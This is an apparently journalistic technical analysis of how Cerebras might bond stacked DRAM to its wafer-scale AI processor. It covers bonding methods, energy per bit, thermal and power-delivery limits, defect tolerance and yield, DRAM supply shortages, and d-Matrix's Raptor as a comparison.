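According to Owen (2026), in *How Cerebras runs a 3T-parameter model on 44 GB chips*, Cerebras considers the number of simultaneous requests a poor way to compare systems and would rather compare total tokens per second per megawatt, with each user getting the same speed. Speed matters because a request that generates 10,000 tokens occupies its cache for 10 seconds at 1,000 tokens per second, but for 100 seconds at 100. A machine with space for 185 requests at the faster speed therefore completes as many requests in a given time as one with space for 1,850 at the slower speed.

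Even with that correction, GPUs probably produce more tokens for the money when contexts are long. Xie and colleagues estimated in May that 24 CS-3 systems cost as much as five GB300 racks, so 59 wafers would cost about as much as 12 racks. At 100 tokens per second, each step takes 10 milliseconds, in which a GPU can read 80 GB at its peak bandwidth of 8 TB/s. A whole rack can read 5.8 TB, enough for K3's weights and the caches of about 1,200 requests of 256k tokens. Twelve racks could serve about 14,000 such requests, against the equivalent of 1,850 on the wafers, or 3,700 if Cerebras reaches 2,000 tokens per second. Real GPUs fall well short of their peak bandwidth, so the actual gap is smaller. Cerebras prefers to compare systems at equal speed. For a customer who needs 1,000 tokens per second, that comparison excludes GPUs if the model can't run that fast on them, however many racks the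 customer buys.

So whether SRAM is economical depends largely on how much customers will pay for speed and whether there are enough of them to fill the pipeline. OpenAI can probably fill one. Xie and colleagues also thought that better cache compression could make Cerebras attractive for models above a trillion weights, given enough simultaneous users. But in May the largest model in regular production on Cerebras's public cloud had only 120 billion weights. The company had withdrawn Llama 3 405B, possibly because it cost too much to serve.

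Cerebras offered K2.6 only to selected business customers. James Wang, its director of product marketing, told VentureBeat that the company couldn't offer six other large models while running K2.6. Each model needs its own set of wafers, with enough memory to hold its weights however low the demand. A company that wanted a private copy of K3 for a few dozen employees would still need most of the 59 wafers.

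## How DRAM is bonded to a processor

A network link is too slow to supply weights during decode, so in the CS-6 the DRAM is supposed to sit directly against the processor. Cerebras has not named the bonding method. Methods differ greatly in how many connections they fit into a square millimetre, which affects whether each core could have its own path to the DRAM or would have to share one with many others.

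### Solder, copper and vias

A finished wafer has circuits and wiring on one side, called the face. Most of its 775-micrometre (µm) thickness is plain silicon. In a face-to-face stack, the two wired sides touch, so signals cross without passing through any silicon. In a face-to-back stack, signals have to pass through the silicon of one of the two pieces. Either way, the manufacturer can make the joint with solder or bare copper.

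Solder is the older method. The manufacturer plates tiny copper pillars with caps of tin-silver solder onto one piece, sets them on matching pads on the other, and melts the solder. Silicon Almanac gives the usual distance between the centres of these "microbumps" as about 40 µm, and 30 µm in the HBM that the Korean company SK hynix makes today. If the contacts form a square grid, their density is:

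contacts per mm² = (1,000 ÷ spacing in µm)²

A spacing of 40 µm gives 625 contacts per mm². The American company d-Matrix joins its planned Raptor processor to DRAM face to face at 36 µm, which gives about 770. Imec expects solder to reach its limit at a spacing of 10 to 5 µm.

Hybrid bonding uses no solder. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The manufacturer embeds copper pads in an insulating layer, usually silicon oxide, on both pieces and polishes the surfaces extremely flat. The copper then sits slightly lower than the oxide, by less than 2.5 nanometres according to Silicon Almanac. The manufacturer cleans the surfaces and treats them with plasma, and a machine aligns the pieces and brings them together. The oxide layers stick at once through weak attraction between molecules. Heating strengthens this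 bond and makes the copper expand until opposite pads meet and fuse.

The contacts can be much closer together because no solder has to melt between them. Intel spaced them 9 µm apart in a test chip, according to *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026), a report on a chip-design conference. TSMC offers 6 µm today and plans 4.5 µm by 2029, according to *TSMC SoIC roadmap targets 2029 chip stacking* (Williams, 2026). For DRAM on logic, *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives 3 µm for a process already in commercial use. *YAP+* (2025), a model of bonding yield, cites research on joining wafers with contacts 0.4 µm apart.

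Hybrid bonding, however, tolerates far less contamination than solder does. Woychik and colleagues warn that a particle only nanometres across can leave a void between the surfaces, and that residue one molecule thick can keep copper pads from joining.

Stacks of more than two layers also need wires that run through the silicon. To make these through-silicon vias, the manufacturer etches deep holes into the wafer, lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper. It then grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper shows. A typical via is 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep. If such vias were 10 µm apart, there would be 10,000 per mm², but the copper would fill about 20% of the silicon, leaving much less room for memory cells. Real chips use far fewer, with just over 5,000 in total on each die of HBM2, an older generation. Thinner silicon allows narrower vias. Woychik and colleagues show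 a stack of eight wafers, each 14 µm thick, with vias 1.2 µm wide.

The table applies the density formula to these joints. Its last column shows how many contacts would fit over one Cerebras core, which occupies about 0.048 mm² (the wafer's area divided by its 970,000 printed cores).

| Joint | Spacing | Contacts per mm² | Contacts per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-Matrix, face to face | 36 µm | 770 | 37 |
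| Microbumps in SK hynix's HBM | 30 µm | 1,100 | 53 |
| Intel's hybrid-bonded test chip | 9 µm | 12,300 | 590 |
| TSMC hybrid bonding, today | 6 µm | 27,800 | 1,320 |
| TSMC hybrid bonding, planned for 2029 | 4.5 µm | 49,400 | 2,350 |
| Hybrid-bonded DRAM (Li and colleagues) | 3 µm | 111,000 | 5,300 |

### Why vertical connections carry more data

HBM's wires must all enter the processor along its edges. Eight HBM4 stacks have 16,384 data wires, each carrying up to 8 gigabits per second, for a total of about 16 TB/s.

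A processor that sits on top of its memory can instead connect through its whole face. The largest ordinary chip, at 858 mm², has room for about 660,000 contacts at a spacing of 36 µm. Some must carry power and control signals, and in Intel's test chip slightly under half carry data. If half carried data here, there would be about 330,000 data wires, 20 times as many as with HBM. Each would need to carry only 0.4 gigabits per second to match the bandwidth of the eight HBM stacks.

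That slow speed is an advantage because it is close to the natural speed of DRAM. HBM has to collect data from many slow blocks of cells and send it out over fewer, faster wires. d-Matrix's *Going Vertical* describes a design that connects each small block of DRAM directly to the processor and runs the signals at a few hundred megahertz. The company says this gives 20 TB/s per stack, about ten times as much as HBM4.

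With hybrid bonding, the number of contacts mostly stops limiting bandwidth. *Network Design for Wafer-Scale Systems with Wafer-on-Wafer Hybrid Bonding* (Iff, Bonato and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a link carrying 2 TB/s in each direction needs only 3.2 mm² of contacts, even at a conservative spacing of 10 µm and a clock speed of 1 GHz. The wiring that leads to the contacts then becomes the tighter constraint. The DRAM itself also limits memory bandwidth. Li and colleagues put the bandwidth per unit of area of hybrid-bonded DRAM at roughly ten times that of HBM, although hybrid bonding provides about 100 times as many contacts per mm² as HBM's microbumps. Closer contacts alone would not make the CS-6's DRAM as fast as its SRAM.

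### Energy per bit

A wire uses energy each time its voltage changes, and a longer wire uses more. HBM also needs a PHY, a set of circuits at each end of the connection that adjusts the voltage and timing of signals sent between chips. HotHardware reported in August 2026 that these circuits often use hundreds of watts in high-end processors. Iff and colleagues explain that hybrid bonds don't need them, because electrically the bonds behave much like the upper layers of wiring on a single chip. In Intel's test chip, moving data across the bond took hardly more energy than moving it within one die. According to HotHardware, Raptor has no PHY either, even though its contacts are 36 µm apart.

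At a January 2026 event at Stanford, Ralph Wittig of the chip designer AMD said that moving data takes about 12 picojoules (pJ) per bit for memory on a circuit board, 3.5 for HBM and 0.2 for a hybrid-bonded connection. At the same event, d-Matrix reported 0.35 pJ per bit from a working test chip with DRAM under the processor. Li and colleagues give 0.66 to 0.88 pJ per bit for hybrid-bonded DRAM, which they say is 77% to 83% less than HBM. At 1 pJ per bit, moving one terabyte per second takes 8 watts.

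| Connection | Energy (pJ per bit) | Power at 20 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on a circuit board (AMD) | 12 | 1,920 W |
| HBM (AMD) | 3.5 | 560 W |
| Hybrid-bonded DRAM (Li and colleagues) | 0.66–0.88 | 106–141 W |
| DRAM face to face at 36 µm (d-Matrix) | 0.35 | 56 W |
| Hybrid-bonded connection (AMD) | 0.2 | 32 W |

d-Matrix's DRAM uses less energy than hybrid-bonded DRAM even though its contacts are much farther apart, probably because the figures cover different parts of the data's path. *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* (2026) takes the 0.88 from a 2020 conference paper whose title describes it as the energy of the "logic-to-memory interface". *Tri-Stack-PIM* (2026) takes the 0.66 from a 2023 paper on a stack with several layers of DRAM. d-Matrix doesn't specify what its 0.35 includes. The figures are good evidence that stacking saves most of the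 energy HBM uses to move data, but not that one type of joint is more efficient than another.

Bonding an existing DRAM design to a processor would miss part of the power saving. Wittig said that moving data, largely sideways, can account for as much as 90% of HBM's power. HBM groups its vias in one part of each die, so data from distant cells must cross the die to reach them. To avoid this, the DRAM needs contacts all over its face, close to the cells they serve, and the processor needs memory controllers spread out in the same way. Li and colleagues describe such a design, in which each core reads the DRAM directly above it and gets other data through the network between cores. This would suit Cerebras, whose cores already work this way with their SRAM.

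### Whole wafers or separate dies

A manufacturer can bond a whole DRAM wafer to a processor wafer, or it can cut up the DRAM wafer, test the dies and place the good ones on the processor wafer one at a time. Woychik and colleagues say that bonding whole wafers is faster and gives the most accurate alignment. But it joins every defective part of one wafer to whatever lies opposite it on the other. Placing tested dies avoids this, and the dies can come from wafers with any layout, but the process takes longer and is less precise. Several of these researchers work for Besi, which makes machines for placing dies, or for NHanced, which assembles stacked chips, but they don't play down the drawbacks of placing dies.

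Chipmakers already have plenty of experience bonding whole wafers. Ahmad and colleagues report that several flash memory manufacturers do it in production. Samsung has also built a DRAM chip by bonding a wafer of memory cells to a wafer that holds their control circuits. *NOVA* (2026) cites two research teams that made taller stacks by bonding four wafers, in 2021 and 2023.

In ordinary production, though, the manufacturer cuts the bonded wafers into chips and throws away the bad ones. Cerebras keeps its wafer whole, so it would have to tolerate any fault in the bond or find a way around it. Its existing spare cores would help with some faults. The bond normally starts at one point and spreads outwards in a "bond wave", one of the problems that Xie and colleagues raised. Voids are most common near the edge, where wafers tend to bend and polishing is less even. Cerebras's engine is a square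 with sides of 21.5 centimetres and a diagonal of 30.4 centimetres, slightly more than the diameter of a standard 30-centimetre wafer. Its corners therefore extend to the edge, where bonding is least reliable.

Temperature also affects alignment across such a large area. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree Celsius. If one wafer is a degree warmer than the other and their centres line up, contacts at the edge will be misaligned by about 0.4 µm. That error is small when neighbouring contacts are 6 µm apart, but if they were 0.4 µm apart, it would connect each pad at the edge to its neighbour's partner. *YAP+* cites alignment to within 50 nanometres in wafer bonding, so manufacturers can evidently control such errors.

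Separate dies can be aligned individually, but Cerebras would need about 1,000 of them to cover the whole engine with a single layer if each were 44.5 mm², the size of the dies in Samsung's new LPDDR6 memory, which is designed mainly for mobile devices. The placement machine that Woychik and colleagues tested is specified to place each die to within 0.2 µm, which is accurate enough for TSMC's present spacing. But any placement could go wrong, and the wafer already holds a complete processor. Larger dies would require fewer placements, but each bad placement would leave more cores without DRAM above them.

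### Matching DRAM to the wafer's 84 fields

Another problem with whole-wafer bonding is that a standard DRAM wafer and Cerebras's wafer have different repeating patterns. Each of Cerebras's 84 fields covers 525 mm², according to *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), and a separate, overlapping exposure adds the wiring between fields. The pattern repeats every 17.9 mm in one direction and every 30.7 mm in the other, figures obtained by dividing the engine's sides by 12 and 7.

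One of these rectangles has about 12.4 times the area of a Samsung LPDDR6 die. If Cerebras bonded such a DRAM wafer to its engine, the gaps between DRAM dies would fall in a different place in each field. The processor's fields are identical, so its contacts have to be in the same place in each one, and many would end up opposite a gap or the wrong contact. The manufacturer could avoid this by placing separate dies in the same arrangement in each field, but to bond whole wafers it would need DRAM made to match the processor's fields.

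*Wafer-scale Memory Techniques*, a patent application by Keeth, DeLaRosa and Nakano (2021), proposes a DRAM wafer of this kind. The wafer is divided into 84 areas in a 12-by-7 grid, the same as Cerebras's, although the application doesn't mention the company. Each area contains four blocks of DRAM called tiles, making 336 in all. Each tile holds 1 GB and delivers 1 TB/s, so the wafer holds 336 GB and delivers 336 TB/s. The areas don't need wires between them because the processor wafer can carry data from one to the next, so the strips between areas can hold fasteners such as screws or rivets. The application shows how a DRAM wafer could fit a wafer-scale processor, but it isn't evidence that anyone has built one.

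Even ordinary microbumps would provide enough contacts for this design. Each tile has 2,816 signal contacts and about 2,400 vias for power, in an area of up to 116 mm². That is an average of only about 45 connections per mm², though the design packs them more closely in stripes. The tiles have 128 data channels each, or about 43,000 in total, so each channel would have to serve roughly 21 of Cerebras's 900,000 active cores.

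Giving each core its own channel would be harder. A channel in this design uses about 48 contacts, including those for power. According to the table of joints, 53 contacts fit over a core at a spacing of 30 µm, but only 37 at 36 µm. Hybrid bonding would fit 590 at 9 µm. But with one channel per core, the DRAM would need about 20 times as many channels, and their control circuits would take space from memory cells. So Cerebras might have cores share channels even if it uses hybrid bonding.

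Keeth and colleagues estimate that their memory would use 1.98 to 2.95 pJ per bit, several times the figures for bonded DRAM in the energy table. Their estimate falls as reads grow from 64 to 1,024 bytes. DRAM has to open a whole row of cells before it can read any part of it, and longer reads spread the energy this takes over more bits, so the estimate probably includes that energy. It may therefore be a better guide to the total energy of reading DRAM than figures for the connection alone. At full bandwidth, the wafer would use about 5.4 kilowatts, in addition to the processor's own power.

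The application also covers stacks of two or four DRAM wafers. To make every wafer identical, the inventors shift the vias sideways by one row of contacts. Each wafer uses the signals that arrive at one row and passes the others on, and the shift brings the next set of signals to that row on the next wafer. Four wafers would hold 1,344 GB, but the total bandwidth would stay at 336 TB/s because the wafers divide the same channels among them. Li and colleagues instead describe an arrangement in which narrow vias give each layer its own data path, so extra layers add both capacity and bandwidth. The number of layers in the "3D-stacked" DRAM that Cerebras promises is therefore a poor guide to its speed unless the company also explains how the layers connect.

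### TSMC's options

TSMC already makes Cerebras's wafers and offers both kinds of hybrid bonding under the name SoIC. Iff and colleagues describe the wafer-on-wafer version as commercially available. TSMC's 2024 annual report says the first generation of its face-to-back chip-on-wafer process is in production. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported in May 2026 that Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, expected stacking DRAM directly on processors to become more important as AI models grow.

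TSMC has another technology, System-on-Wafer, which sounds like Cerebras's approach but starts with separate chips. SemiWiki describes two versions. In one, TSMC arranges finished chips on a wafer and builds wiring over them to connect them. In the other, it makes a wafer-sized layer of wiring first, then attaches the chips. In both versions, it can test the chips beforehand and leave out the bad ones. The largest designs cover about 40 times the area of the biggest ordinary chip.

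TSMC plans to combine System-on-Wafer with SoIC to put memory or logic on top of the chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to go 3D with wafer-sized processors* reports that TSMC expected the combination to be ready for large-scale production by 2027. If Cerebras used it, it could bond DRAM to ordinary-sized processors, test each stack and assemble the good ones into something as large as a wafer. That would avoid much of the risk of bonding to an uncut wafer. But the processors would have to communicate through wiring added during packaging, and Cerebras would give up the continuous silicon that sets its engine apart.

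Cerebras probably doesn't intend to do that, since it describes the CS-6 as combining "wafer-scale SRAM and compute" with DRAM. The DRAM wafer it showed earlier suggests whole-wafer bonding. Bonding tested DRAM dies to an uncut processor wafer would also fit the description, without requiring a memory maker to produce a DRAM wafer in Cerebras's unusual 12-by-7 layout.

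## Heat, power and defects when DRAM covers a whole wafer

If Cerebras bonds a DRAM wafer to its engine, the DRAM will sit directly against a processor that already uses more than 40 kilowatts in the CS-4. Heat makes DRAM lose its data faster. The extra wafer also has to fit between the engine and either its cooling or its power supply. A fault in the DRAM could disable part of a working processor.

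### Why heat is bad for DRAM

The charge in a DRAM cell leaks out through the transistor that connects the cell to its wire. According to *Architectural Techniques for Improving NAND Flash Memory Reliability* (2018), a cell loses its data within milliseconds to seconds, and how long it holds data falls exponentially as it gets hotter. In DDR3 modules, an older generation of DRAM, the usual refresh interval of 64 milliseconds halves above 85 °C, as *Understanding and Improving the Latency of DRAM-Based Memory Systems* (2017) explains.

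These intervals have to suit the weakest cell, so most cells could go longer between refreshes. *Reducing DRAM Latency at Low Cost by Exploiting Heterogeneity* (2016) describes tests in which memory could be read without errors at refresh intervals of up to 192 milliseconds at 85 °C and 640 milliseconds at 55 °C. A designer can't simply use up this margin, though. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) points out that the retention time of some cells varies and that the heat of packaging affects these cells, which makes them hard to identify in the factory.

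Refreshing more often reduces bandwidth, because a block of DRAM can't deliver data while it rewrites a row. The loss can be small if the blocks are small. d-Matrix's Raptor, which has its logic above its DRAM, allows the memory to reach 105 °C and refreshes it every 4 milliseconds. Digital Citizen's *d Matrix Raptor 3D DRAM Targets 100 TB/s Bandwidth* reports that this uses only 1.37% of the bandwidth. Each block has 1,366 rows, so it must refresh one about every 2.9 microseconds, and the reported loss implies that each refresh takes about 40 nanoseconds. If a block had 65,536 rows and refreshed them one at a time, each every 4 milliseconds, it would be refreshing about two thirds of the time.

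Cerebras could probably run its DRAM hot if a manufacturer designed the memory to run hot, but it would have more trouble with a standard design. Refreshing the DRAM more often also takes more power, which adds to the heat.

### How hot stacked memory gets

imec simulated a GPU with memory on top and got temperatures that would rule out a working product. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) describes the design: four HBM stacks, each with twelve DRAM dies, sit directly on the GPU, and the cooler sits on top of the memory. Under a realistic AI training workload, the GPU peaked at 141.7 °C. With the same cooling and the HBM beside the GPU, the peak was 69.1 °C.

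The researchers then brought the stacked design down to 70.8 °C by merging memory stacks, making better use of "thermal silicon" (silicon added to conduct heat), cooling the package from both sides and slowing the GPU. Halving the GPU's clock speed lowered the peak from 120 °C to below 100 °C, but made training 28% slower. That step accounts for a little over 20 degrees, so most of the 71-degree drop came from changes to the package and cooling. Imec found that even with the slower clock, the stacked design did more computing per unit of package area than the conventional one.

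*Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference* (Liu, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) modelled a processor of ordinary size under eight layers of DRAM. Its simulator slows the processor whenever it would exceed 0.7 watts per square millimetre. With that limit, the logic stayed below 73 °C and the DRAM below 70 °C, so the memory never needed extra refreshes. *DeepStack* (2026) searched for good stacked designs, and those with the highest throughput stayed under 0.8 watts per square millimetre.

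Dividing the power of Cerebras's wafers by their area of 46,225 mm² allows a comparison with these limits. A CS-3 draws about 23 kilowatts, or 0.50 watts per mm². Xie and colleagues put a CS-4 rack at 125 to 135 kilowatts, or 42 to 45 kilowatts for each of its three wafers. These figures include losses and other electronics, so the silicon uses somewhat less.

| Design | Watts per mm² |
|---|---|
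| Raptor's logic (Digital Citizen) | about 0.5 |
| CS-3 wafer | 0.50 |
| Limit set by Liu and colleagues | 0.7 |
| Highest-throughput designs in *DeepStack* | below 0.8 |
| CS-4 wafer | 0.90–0.97 |

A CS-3 wafer would stay within the limits used in these simulations, but a CS-4 wafer wouldn't. To get down to 0.7 watts per mm², Cerebras would have to cut the CS-4's power by about a quarter. The DRAM would add another 0.12 watts per mm² of heat, based on Keeth and colleagues' estimate of 5.4 kilowatts for a DRAM wafer at full bandwidth.

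The limits depend on the cooling, however, and Cerebras uses unusually strong cooling. In May, Xie and colleagues reported that water reaches the CS-3's wafer at about 21 °C, while Nvidia allows up to 45 °C for its GB200 racks. About 100 litres flow past each wafer per minute, so the water warms by less than 4 °C. Cooling wafers this way requires many chillers in the data centre. Xie and colleagues expected the CS-4 to need much less water per kilowatt, which would make it easier to install but would let the water warm by 8 to 10 °C.

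*DeepStack* lists more radical cooling methods from research, such as liquid channels between the layers of a stack and channels through the chip that can remove 14.1 kilowatts per square centimetre, about 150 times the CS-4's average heat density. Making such channels across a whole wafer without disturbing the cores or the bond would be a major project in itself.

### Power on one side, water on the other

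The CS-3's wafer runs at about 1 volt, and Cerebras says the CS-4 uses almost the same voltage for nearly twice the power. A CS-4 wafer must therefore draw more than 40,000 amperes. The power a conductor loses as heat rises with the square of the current, so doubling the current through the CS-3's power-delivery path would have quadrupled its losses.

Cerebras instead shortened the path from the power converters to the wafer. In the CS-3, 84 converters, one for each field of the wafer, sit on the opposite side of a circuit board from the wafer. The CS-4's converters are about 0.5 millimetres from the wafer, with no circuit board between them. Cerebras gives the distance on a conventional GPU as about 50 millimetres. Cerebras calls the CS-4's converters AC/DC in its post, but ServeTheHome calls them DC-DC, which makes more sense because up to 30 modules per wafer at the front of the rack already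 turn the incoming alternating current into direct current at 54.5 volts. The converters next to the wafer only have to lower the voltage.

Water flows through cold plates on the other side. The CS-3's plate is copper, with fine channels for the water and a polished surface that presses against the silicon. The plate and the silicon can slide against each other as they expand at different rates. In the CS-4, each wafer's module measures the water's temperature and flow, adjusts the flow, and can shut off the power if it detects a leak.

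Both faces of the wafer are therefore in use, so the DRAM has to go between the wafer and one of these systems. ServeTheHome and Tom's Hardware report that Cerebras will stack it "on top of" the wafer, but this doesn't establish which face they mean, because the CS-4 holds its wafers upright.

**DRAM on the cooled side.** All of the processor's heat would have to pass through the DRAM to reach the cold plate. For a flat layer, the temperature difference from one side to the other is:

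temperature difference = power per area × thickness ÷ thermal conductivity

Liu and colleagues assume DRAM dies 30 µm thick, separated by 10 µm of filler with a fiftieth of silicon's thermal conductivity. At the CS-4's power density, each die and its filler would add about 5 °C, nearly all of it from the filler. One layer of DRAM would be tolerable, but eight would add about 40 °C, and more above the busiest cores. Hybrid bonding needs no filler, so it should block less heat.

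This position also makes the memory harder to connect. The power supply probably connects to the wired face of the engine, as in most high-power chips, and the cold plate probably touches the plain back. DRAM on the back would need vias through the processor wafer, and Cerebras would have to grind that wafer thin without breaking it.

**DRAM on the supply side.** If the DRAM wafer sat between the processor and the power supply, the wired faces of the two wafers could meet directly and the processor could stay against the cold plate. But all of the processor's current would have to pass through the DRAM wafer. The design by Keeth and colleagues has about 2,400 power vias in each of its 336 tiles, or about 800,000 in total. If half carried current in and half carried it back, each would carry about 0.1 amperes. A copper via 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep has a resistance of about 0.04 ohms, so the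 voltage would drop by about 9 millivolts over the round trip, or about 1% of the supply voltage. The vias would produce nearly 400 watts of heat.

So the current is probably manageable, although this estimate leaves out the resistance of the joints and any sideways wiring. The bigger risk is wear, because strong currents gradually move copper atoms. Cerebras might want several times as many vias, and each would take space from memory cells.

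DRAM on the supply side would also be hot, because it would lie against the hot logic and its own heat would have to escape mainly through the processor. imec's remedy of cooling both sides would be difficult because the converters are in the way. However, the CS-3 has cold plates on its converters, so some heat could leave in that direction.

The supply side looks like the better place for the DRAM when the processor uses as much power as the CS-4's. Faster refresh can make up for warm DRAM, but if heat can't leave the processor, Cerebras has to slow the processor down. The cooled side would also be possible with a single thin layer of DRAM or a processor that uses less power.

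### Why a bad DRAM block is worse than a bad core

Cerebras already sells wafers with defects, because its cores are small and interchangeable. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) works through an example with 0.001 defects per square millimetre, the reported rate for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. A wafer-scale engine would then have about 46 defects, and if each disabled one 0.05 mm² core, the engine would lose a little over 2 mm² of silicon. On a wafer of large GPUs at the same defect rate, 59 defects would disable 361 mm², because each GPU core covers about 6 mm².

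When a core fails, a nearby spare takes its place and the network sends data around the fault. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* traces this approach to memory makers, who have long built spare cells into their chips. The first engine had 1 to 1.5% extra cores, plus spare network links. The current one has about 8% more cores than it enables, or 70,000 spares for an expected 46 defects. Spares need to far outnumber defects because a spare is only useful close to the fault, and defects can cluster.

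Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras also adjusts the wiring during manufacture, using separate masks for each batch of wafers so that the upper metal layers route around bad cores. Nearly every wafer is usable as a result. But the manufacturer has to finish those layers before bonding DRAM to them, so if the bonding damages something, Cerebras can no longer change the wiring and must rely on the network to work around the fault.

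A bad block of DRAM could affect many more cores than a bad core does. With the 128 channels per tile that Keeth and colleagues propose, one dead channel would cut off about 21 cores from the memory above them, and a dead tile would cut off about 2,700. These cores would still work, but they would have to fetch data from other parts of the wafer. All the cores working on a layer have to finish before the next layer can start, so a few slow ones could delay the rest. Cerebras could disable the slow cores instead, but it would lose working cores and their SRAM.

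An electrical short could be worse still. If the DRAM sits on the supply side, a short between its power vias would draw current meant for the processor, and the network can't route around that.

DRAM makers can repair many smaller faults by switching in spare rows or blocks. Digital Citizen reports that Raptor has 8 to 9% spare blocks, and that its logic can correct two faulty symbols in every 128 bytes it reads. Cerebras would probably need similar spares and error correction. Error correction would also help with cells that weaken after bonding, when the manufacturer can no longer replace the DRAM.

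### Untested wafers or tested dies

The number of faults Cerebras would have to tolerate depends partly on whether its manufacturer bonds a whole DRAM wafer or places tested dies one by one. Suppose that 336 blocks of DRAM cover the engine, and that each works with 99% probability once the DRAM maker has used its spares. If a single bad block made the product useless:

chance of a good wafer = 0.99³³⁶ ≈ 3%

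If the dies are tested first, only their placement can go wrong. At an illustrative success rate of 99.9% per placement, the chance that all 336 succeed is 71%. Yield therefore depends heavily on small failure rates and on whether the design can tolerate a few bad blocks.

| Method | Average number of bad blocks | Chance of none | Bad blocks the design must tolerate to use at least 90% of wafers |
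|---|---|---|---|
| One untested wafer, 99% of blocks good | 3.4 | 3% | 6 |
| Tested dies, 99.9% of placements good | 0.3 | 71% | 1 |
| Tested dies, 99% of placements good | 3.4 | 3% | 6 |
| Four untested wafers, 99% of blocks good | 13.4 | about 1 in 700,000 | 18 |

Testing the dies before placing them is only worthwhile if placement causes fewer faults than testing avoids. If 1% of placements fail, Cerebras is no better off than with an untested wafer. An engine that could work without six of its 336 blocks, less than 2% of the DRAM, would make whole-wafer bonding practical even if each block had only a 99% chance of working. This seems the more natural route, since Cerebras already relies on tolerating defects. But the example assumes that faults are independent, and a bonding void near the edge could disable several neighbouring blocks at once.

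Throwing away some bonded wafers might also be affordable, though wasting scarce wafers might matter more than the money. Xie and colleagues put the price of TSMC's wafer at about $20,000, before the custom masks, in a system whose parts cost about $450,000. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At that price, the 336 GB on Keeth and colleagues' DRAM wafer would cost about $8,000 to $15,000. If half of all bonded pairs failed, the second engine and DRAM wafer needed for each working pair would add roughly $30,000, or about 7% of the system's parts cost, plus the masks and the bonding.

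### Who could make the DRAM

SK hynix is an obvious candidate. TrendForce reports that the company plans to offer DRAM stacked on logic and is already working on the bottom dies of HBM4 with TSMC, which makes Cerebras's wafers. But Cerebras would have to compete with much bigger customers for SK hynix's attention. The first major clients for SK hynix's custom HBM were Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Leads Custom HBM4E Push with NVIDIA, Microsoft* (2025). Samsung is also researching new kinds of 3D DRAM.

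A smaller supplier might be easier to persuade. PieceMakers, a Taiwanese designer backed by the DRAM maker Nanya, develops custom memory that attaches directly to a processor by hybrid bonding. It plans to ship stacked DRAM in 2027 (Downing, 2026, *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM*). Its main target is AI in smaller devices, so a wafer-sized product would be a big step. But d-Matrix's test chip shows that a young company can get custom DRAM made. Raptor itself is due next year (Knight, 2026, *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits*).

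Cerebras would be ordering DRAM during a severe shortage. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year, to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. The average price must therefore have risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier. By August, memory makers had already allocated much of their 2027 capacity, according to Han's *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (2026). Industry sources told Han in October that they expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters (*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, 2026).

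The worst of the DRAM shortage may be over before Cerebras needs DRAM in quantity, because the CS-6 comes after the CS-5 of 2027. But Samsung has warned that the shortage could last until 2028 (Amir, 2026, *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*). TrendForce expects price rises to slow during 2027, but its quarterly forecasts still add up to an increase of 8 to 31% over the year. Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman expects the shortage to last "at least the next several years" and ranks memory second only to TSMC's factory space among supply problems (Podcast Digest, 2026, *Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman on the Future of Data Centres*).

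Cerebras is already paying more because of the shortage, even though its engines contain no DRAM. Xie and colleagues raised their estimated cost of the parts for a CS-3 and its memory server from $350,000 to $450,000 because of memory prices. The server uses 6 TB of standard memory, which Cerebras can buy from several makers, but a shortage of one custom part could stop production of the CS-6.

Cerebras would need little DRAM by the industry's standards. OpenAI has ordered 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing, enough to power about 17,000 wafers at the CS-4's consumption. Giving each wafer 336 GB of DRAM at the forecast HBM4 price would cost about $140 million to $250 million, or roughly a tenth of a percent of one quarter's DRAM revenue. A large DRAM maker could find that much capacity, but it has little reason to prioritize the order while it can sell all its standard memory at several times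 last year's price.

A DRAM wafer that matched the engine's 12-by-7 layout would also have no other buyers, so the maker would be left with unsold stock if Cerebras cancelled or delayed the CS-6. The maker would probably want Cerebras to pay for the design and reserve capacity well before the CS-6 brought in any revenue.

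## d-Matrix's Raptor, a processor bonded to DRAM

d-Matrix, a startup in Santa Clara, California, has published far more about its own processor with stacked DRAM than Cerebras has about the CS-6. It described the design, called Raptor, at the same Hot Chips conference. ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the fullest account of the talk. d-Matrix plans to use chips of ordinary size, each bonded to its own DRAM die. A card of them should hold 32 GB and read it at about 100 TB/s.

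### From Corsair to Raptor

Like Cerebras, d-Matrix started with SRAM. Its current product, Corsair, is a plug-in card with eight chips that do much of their arithmetic inside the memory arrays. *CORSAIR* (Bhoja, 2025) reports that each card has 2 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB/s. The card also has 256 GB of ordinary low-power DRAM, but its bandwidth is only 400 GB/s, 1/375 of the SRAM's.

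A full rack has 64 Corsair cards and 128 GB of SRAM in total. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a rack can run models with up to 100 billion weights entirely in SRAM. Kimi K3's 1.5 TB of weights would need 12 such racks. Unlike Cerebras, d-Matrix conceded in March 2026 that its SRAM approach is inadequate for the largest models.

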